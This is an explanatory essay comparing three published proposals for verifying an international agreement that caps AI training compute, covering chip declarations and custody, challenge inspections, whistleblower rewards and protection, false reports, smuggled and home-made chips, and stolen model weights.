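No such agreement exists, but researchers have published three detailed proposals for the evidence it could use. The earliest, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, is a survey of methods by Aaron Scher and another researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. MIRI warns that superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people at every mental task, could cause human extinction. In July 2025, Baker and colleagues described six "layers" of evidence in a working paper that had not yet been formally peer reviewed. Four months later, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) published a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

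Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that would ban training runs of more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations, about a third of what DeepSeek used for V3. The United States and China would form the treaty's executive council, which could act only if both agreed. A technical body would keep the records and coordinate inspections. They acknowledge that governments don't yet have the political will to sign.

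| | *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | Baker and colleagues | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of cluster covered | Perhaps even fairly small data centres | Thousands of chips | More than 16 H100-equivalents |
| Declarations | Chips at each site | Who owns large clusters and how they use them | Location, type, number and serial numbers, updated every 90 days |
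| Custody of chips | Count the chips, then use cameras or location checks to make sure they stay | Follow random samples from factory to destruction | Follow all new AI chips from the factory, with 14 days' notice of each move |
| Inspections | Could begin without new technology | A supplement to stronger methods | Continuous monitoring of declared sites, plus up to 20 short-notice visits a year in each country |
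| Human sources | Whistleblowers and interviews | Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | The same, with asylum for whistleblowers |
| Stolen weights | Security to keep weights inside monitored data centres | Encryption that only approved chips can undo | No article on detection |

Three of Baker and colleagues' layers are technical: security features inside chips, devices that read the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. These layers mostly show what known chips are doing. They deal with undeclared chips through custody checks and through chips or servers that will not run without authorisation. The three human layers can help with both tasks.

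An agreement that covers smaller clusters needs more evidence. Baker and colleagues limit their scheme to clusters of thousands of chips, partly to avoid intruding on small users. Scher and colleagues chose 16 chips because 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take two years to reach their treaty's ceiling. Governments would therefore have to keep track of far more owners under their treaty than under Baker and colleagues' scheme.

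### From the factory to the data centre

If a factory in Taiwan made 1,000 chips for a data centre in Shanghai, the draft treaty would require monitoring from manufacture through testing, packaging, assembly and sale. The technical body would receive at least 14 days' notice of the shipment and would have to approve it. The sending and receiving governments would agree the route and custody with the technical body, and inspectors could watch the transfer. China would add the chips to its register when they arrived. Taiwan might not be able to sign the treaty, so Scher and colleagues suggest a separate arrangement like the one that lets IAEA inspectors into Taiwan's nuclear sites.

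The notice requirement also covers later moves, including those within a country, which matching export and import declarations can miss. A violator would not give notice, and a register updated every 90 days could miss the chips' absence. By Scher and colleagues' figures, 1,000 H100s could reach the training ceiling in about 12 days, so they could leave a declared site, complete the training and return before the next update. The treaty therefore also calls for inspectors, cameras or sensors to monitor declared sites continuously.

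Grunewald and Fist's 2025 proposal for American export controls is less demanding. They recommended that companies notify BIS within a month of starting a transaction that changes the foreign location or ownership of more than 100 restricted items, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs New AI Chip Notification Requirement, Whistleblower Program, Researchers Say*. These notices would help BIS reconstruct a chip's route, but they would usually arrive too late for inspectors to watch the chip move.

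Baker and colleagues' random sampling would be cheaper than tracking every chip, and it works well for detecting large violations. If a country has declared a million chips and secretly moved 1,000 of them, inspectors who try to locate 3,000 randomly chosen chips have about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. If it has moved only 100, the chance is about 26%. Sampling is therefore better suited to a limit of thousands of chips than to a limit of 16. It can't detect chips that were never declared, so inspectors would still need a reliable count at the factory.

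### Inspections and building plans

The draft treaty would allow challenge inspections of suspected secret sites. These are short-notice visits at another country's request, an idea taken from the Chemical Weapons Convention. The host would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours of the council's decision. Until then, foreign officials could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it.

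Those officials would have to be nearby already. A cluster of 1,000 H100s is only 125 servers, which a few lorries could remove in a night. The empty racks and heavy power supply would still look suspicious, but they wouldn't show how many chips had been there.

The more serious weakness is that the council must approve each inspection by consensus, so China or the United States could block an inspection on its own soil. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. A veto would look like an admission of guilt, and the other government could respond with sanctions or, under the draft, sabotage. But a country might also veto an inspection to protect unrelated military secrets at the site. The draft also lets the inspected country reject individual inspectors.

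Baker and colleagues suggest adapting the IAEA's practice of checking building plans and visiting during construction, so that inspectors can make sure a data centre has no concealed rooms before it opens. An H100 needs about 2 kilowatts, so a room with 5 megawatts of spare power and cooling could run about 2,500 of them. The plans would show that capacity more clearly than a visit to the finished building. These checks work only if the owner declares the building early enough. Iran and the IAEA disagreed about how early Iran had to declare its Fordow site.

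### What insiders can know

A secret cluster needs people to buy the servers, install them, wire the building and maintain the cooling. Most of them would know only part of the project. An electrician might know that a hall contains AI servers, and a purchasing clerk that someone ordered 2,000 chips, but neither could recognise a violation without knowing what the owner had declared. Baker and colleagues therefore propose letting employees see some of their employer's declarations in confidence. They also want employees to meet verifiers regularly in person. If everyone attends, going to a meeting doesn't mark somebody out as a whistleblower.

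Published credits give an idea of how many people could know about a large project. Baker and colleagues count 287 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, and these lists probably leave out most of those who built and maintained the data centres. If 200 people know enough to report a violation and each has a 1% chance of doing so in a given year, the chance of at least one report that year is about 87%, compared with about 18% if only 20 people know.

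A government would try to keep the group small and choose people it trusted. The calculation also assumes that each person decides independently whether to talk, which is unlikely if they have all seen a colleague punished for talking. AI could also reduce how many engineers a project needs, although Baker and colleagues expect some people to remain in construction, maintenance and management.

Interviews can reveal information that people did not intend to disclose. If two technicians separately give different answers about how many racks they installed, inspectors have a reason to count the racks. But the draft treaty would allow officials from a researcher's own country to oversee interviews. If officials could also oversee interviews with technicians, few technicians would contradict their government's declaration. Better lie detectors could make interviews more reliable, but Baker and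 colleagues don't recommend developing them because governments could abuse the technology.

### Rewards and protection

American law already offers large rewards for some kinds of information. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects. The False Claims Act lets private individuals sue companies for defrauding the government and keep a share of the money. In 2022 such lawsuits accounted for about 70% of cases under the act and about 90% of the $2.2 billion recovered, according to Export Compliance Daily.

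In June 2025 Grunewald and Fist urged Congress to allow similar rewards and lawsuits for export violations, and to protect people who report them from retaliation by their employers. They also wanted BIS to review reports quickly, because delays had made other programmes less effective. That year, Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would set up a reward programme at BIS.

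On the SEC's terms, a $100 million penalty would earn the whistleblower between $10 million and $30 million. This could persuade an employee of an American server company to risk their career. A warehouse worker in Shenzhen who knows about a smuggler with no American assets would have less reason to come forward, because BIS might never collect a penalty to share. Under an international agreement, the violator could be a government, so the other members would probably have to pay any reward. Scher and colleagues left rewards out of their draft, noting that rewards might look like paying people to betray their country.

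The draft instead emphasises protection. It would ban retaliation, override confidentiality agreements, and offer asylum and travel documents to whistleblowers and their families. American law has precedents for this. A 1949 act let the CIA bring in up to 100 defectors a year with their families, and a 1992 act allowed up to 750 visas for scientists from the former Soviet Union. But asylum does little for someone who cannot leave the country or whose relatives would have to stay behind.

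Another part of the draft could endanger whistleblowers because it requires the technical body to give the United States and China everything it receives that is relevant to compliance, without filtering. Read literally, this requirement would send a Chinese engineer's report about a secret site to the Chinese government. A separate clause protects the engineer's name, but the details in the report could identify the engineer if only 20 people knew about the site. The safest channel might be a foreign intelligence service that never tells the technical body about the report.

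### False and planted reports

Offers of money or asylum also attract people who give false information. An Iraqi asylum seeker in Germany, code-named Curveball, claimed that Iraq had mobile biological weapons factories. The United States used his story to justify invading Iraq in 2003, and he later admitted making it up.

A government could plant false reports, for example to get inspectors into a rival's military base, or to use up one of the year's 20 visits on a warehouse in its own territory where nothing is hidden.

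Inspectors can guard against false reports by asking for details they can check without a visit, such as serial numbers, delivery dates and suppliers' names. If a whistleblower gives the serial number of a server in Xinjiang and the manufacturer's records place it in Malaysia, the claim becomes much more credible. But a government that planted the report could have copied a genuine serial number, so a match would justify an inspection but not a public accusation.

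### Adding the evidence together

Suppose an agreement relies on satellite images, trade records and whistleblowers, and each has a 30% chance of detecting a given secret site in a year. If they are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%, so together they have about a 66% chance of detecting it.

Three sources together detect fewer violators if they fail for the same reasons than if they fail independently. Suppose half of all violators are too careful for any of the three sources to detect, and each source independently detects 60% of the rest. Each source still detects 30% of all violators, but together they detect only about 47%. If all three alarms came from the same intelligence tip, which had reached analysts by different routes, together they would detect only 30%.

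One source of evidence can also make another harder to evade. Baker and colleagues give the example of a state that puts a data centre underwater to hide it from satellites. Few companies know how to build one, so the state would have to trust outsiders who might reveal it.

A cheat can choose which kind of violation to attempt, so extra evidence is most useful where detection is weakest. If inspectors have a 66% chance of finding a secret data centre but a 20% chance of noticing chips that leave a factory unrecorded, a cheat who wants to avoid being caught will take chips from the factory. Raising the chance of finding the data centre to 90% would hardly change the risk of being caught.

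More sources also produce more false alarms. If each of the three sources wrongly flags 2% of 2,000 honest industrial sites each year, inspectors who respond to any alarm will have about 118 honest sites to investigate, nearly six times the treaty's limit of 20 challenge inspections. If they wait for two sources to agree, they will investigate only two or three honest sites, but their chance of detecting a secret site will fall from 66% to about 22%.

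Starting with simple inquiries could ease this trade-off. Baker and colleagues suggest asking for an explanation first, then using a focused investigation and more intrusive checks if doubts remain. If simple inquiries clear 90% of the honest sites, about 12 sites will be left, and inspectors can visit them all. The chance of detection stays at 66%, provided the owner of the secret site can't give a convincing false explanation for the alarm.

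### Chips acquired before the agreement

An agreement that only tracks new chips from the factory will miss the millions already in use. The draft treaty would require owners to declare any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, and governments would check the declarations against several years of sales records. Foreign inspectors could examine samples of those records. Governments could also buy chips from their owners or subsidise electricity for owners who move their chips to monitored sites.

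Scher and colleagues would have the largest clusters registered first, allowing one day for those above 10,000 H100-equivalents, 10 days for those above 1,000, 100 days for those above 100, and two years for the rest. Each deadline is roughly the time a cluster at the bottom of its range would need to reach the training ceiling, but the largest clusters could reach it much sooner, in under three hours with 100,000 H100s. The treaty text is stricter about the smallest clusters, giving governments 120 days to locate all of them.

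Smuggled chips are the hardest to account for. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers had brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. With a range that wide, inspectors can't tell whether a declaration of 500,000 smuggled chips is complete or leaves out another 100,000. Owners may also hesitate to declare them. An amnesty could encourage honesty, but not from a government that wanted to hide some chips. Informants and black-market investigations might find part of a hidden stock, but none of the proposals explains how inspectors could confirm they had found it all.

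### Chips made at home

A country that makes its own chips can hide some before they are shipped. The draft agreement would put monitors in chip factories and stop production at any factory they couldn't monitor. Scher and colleagues cite a 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, which let inspectors weigh, and sometimes X-ray, large vehicles leaving former missile factories. Chips would be harder to catch this way than missiles, which need a large vehicle, because hundreds of bare chips would fit in a suitcase.

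Monitors would therefore have to count chips inside the factory, including the faulty ones. Suppose a factory processes 10,000 silicon wafers a month, each with 60 chips. If 65% of the chips work but the factory reports 60%, it can hide 30,000 working chips a month among the rejects. The draft treats broken chips as working ones until inspectors certify their destruction. Applied to factory rejects, this rule would prevent such hiding, as long as the monitors also knew how many wafers went in.

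A secret chip factory would be harder to deal with. Sales of foreign chipmaking machines and memory to China would give some warning, though less as China develops its own suppliers.

### Small sites

Scher and colleagues rate how useful different methods of international verification are for finding computing clusters of various sizes. They rate satellite images as very useful for clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents, somewhat useful at 1,000 and not useful at 100. They rate sales records, black-market investigations and whistleblowers as very useful even at 16. These ratings are judgements, not test results, and the high rating for whistleblowers is doubtful because a small site needs few staff, which leaves few people who could report it.

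A state could divide 10,000 chips into 625 groups of 16, each of which would look like a lawful small cluster. The treaty prohibits splitting clusters to avoid monitoring, and its technical body could order a country to move its chips to fewer sites. But someone would first have to notice that the groups belonged to one project. Records of sales to related buyers seem the most likely clue.

### Stolen weights

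None of the three proposals offers a way to discover that a state has stolen a model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends strong security to keep weights inside a data centre, and close monitoring of that site. Baker and colleagues mention encrypting weights so that only approved chips can use them. Both would make theft harder, but they wouldn't help find a stolen copy.

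The draft treaty might even let a thief use a stolen model openly. It allows governments to keep running existing models on monitored chips, and it doesn't require them to show how they got the weights. An agreement could require operators to declare where their models came from. Inspectors could then check those declarations using the developer's hashes and the statistical tests of model origin. Developers would have to trust the inspectors with their weights or trust a secure method for comparing them.

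### The fear of spying

Governments may object that a register of data centres would give their rivals a list of targets. Baker and colleagues reply that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. They also argue that a data centre's location is much less sensitive than its weights or code, so a state could disclose the location without exposing the weights or code. Escorts could accompany inspectors, as they do at nuclear sites, and interviewers could keep to an agreed list of subjects.

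The draft treaty would allow military and intelligence data centres to use more automated checks and admit fewer foreigners. This would make the agreement easier to accept, but those sites are obvious places to hide chips.

Smaller countries would have a different complaint. The technical body can't withhold information from the United States or China, so a French or Indian register would go straight to both governments. Baker and colleagues suggest an independent inspectorate might be easier to trust, although it would take longer to set up and would lack a major power's intelligence services. A national inspectorate could instead employ citizens of other countries to conduct interviews.

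The draft also forbids interference with national technical means, as Cold War treaties did. Those treaties mainly protected satellites, but the draft's definition includes "cyber" capabilities. A government could reasonably ask whether it could still expel a foreign hacker from its networks. The draft requires monitoring to respect international law, but governments disagree about what that law permits in cyberspace. They would probably want a list of permitted methods before they signed.
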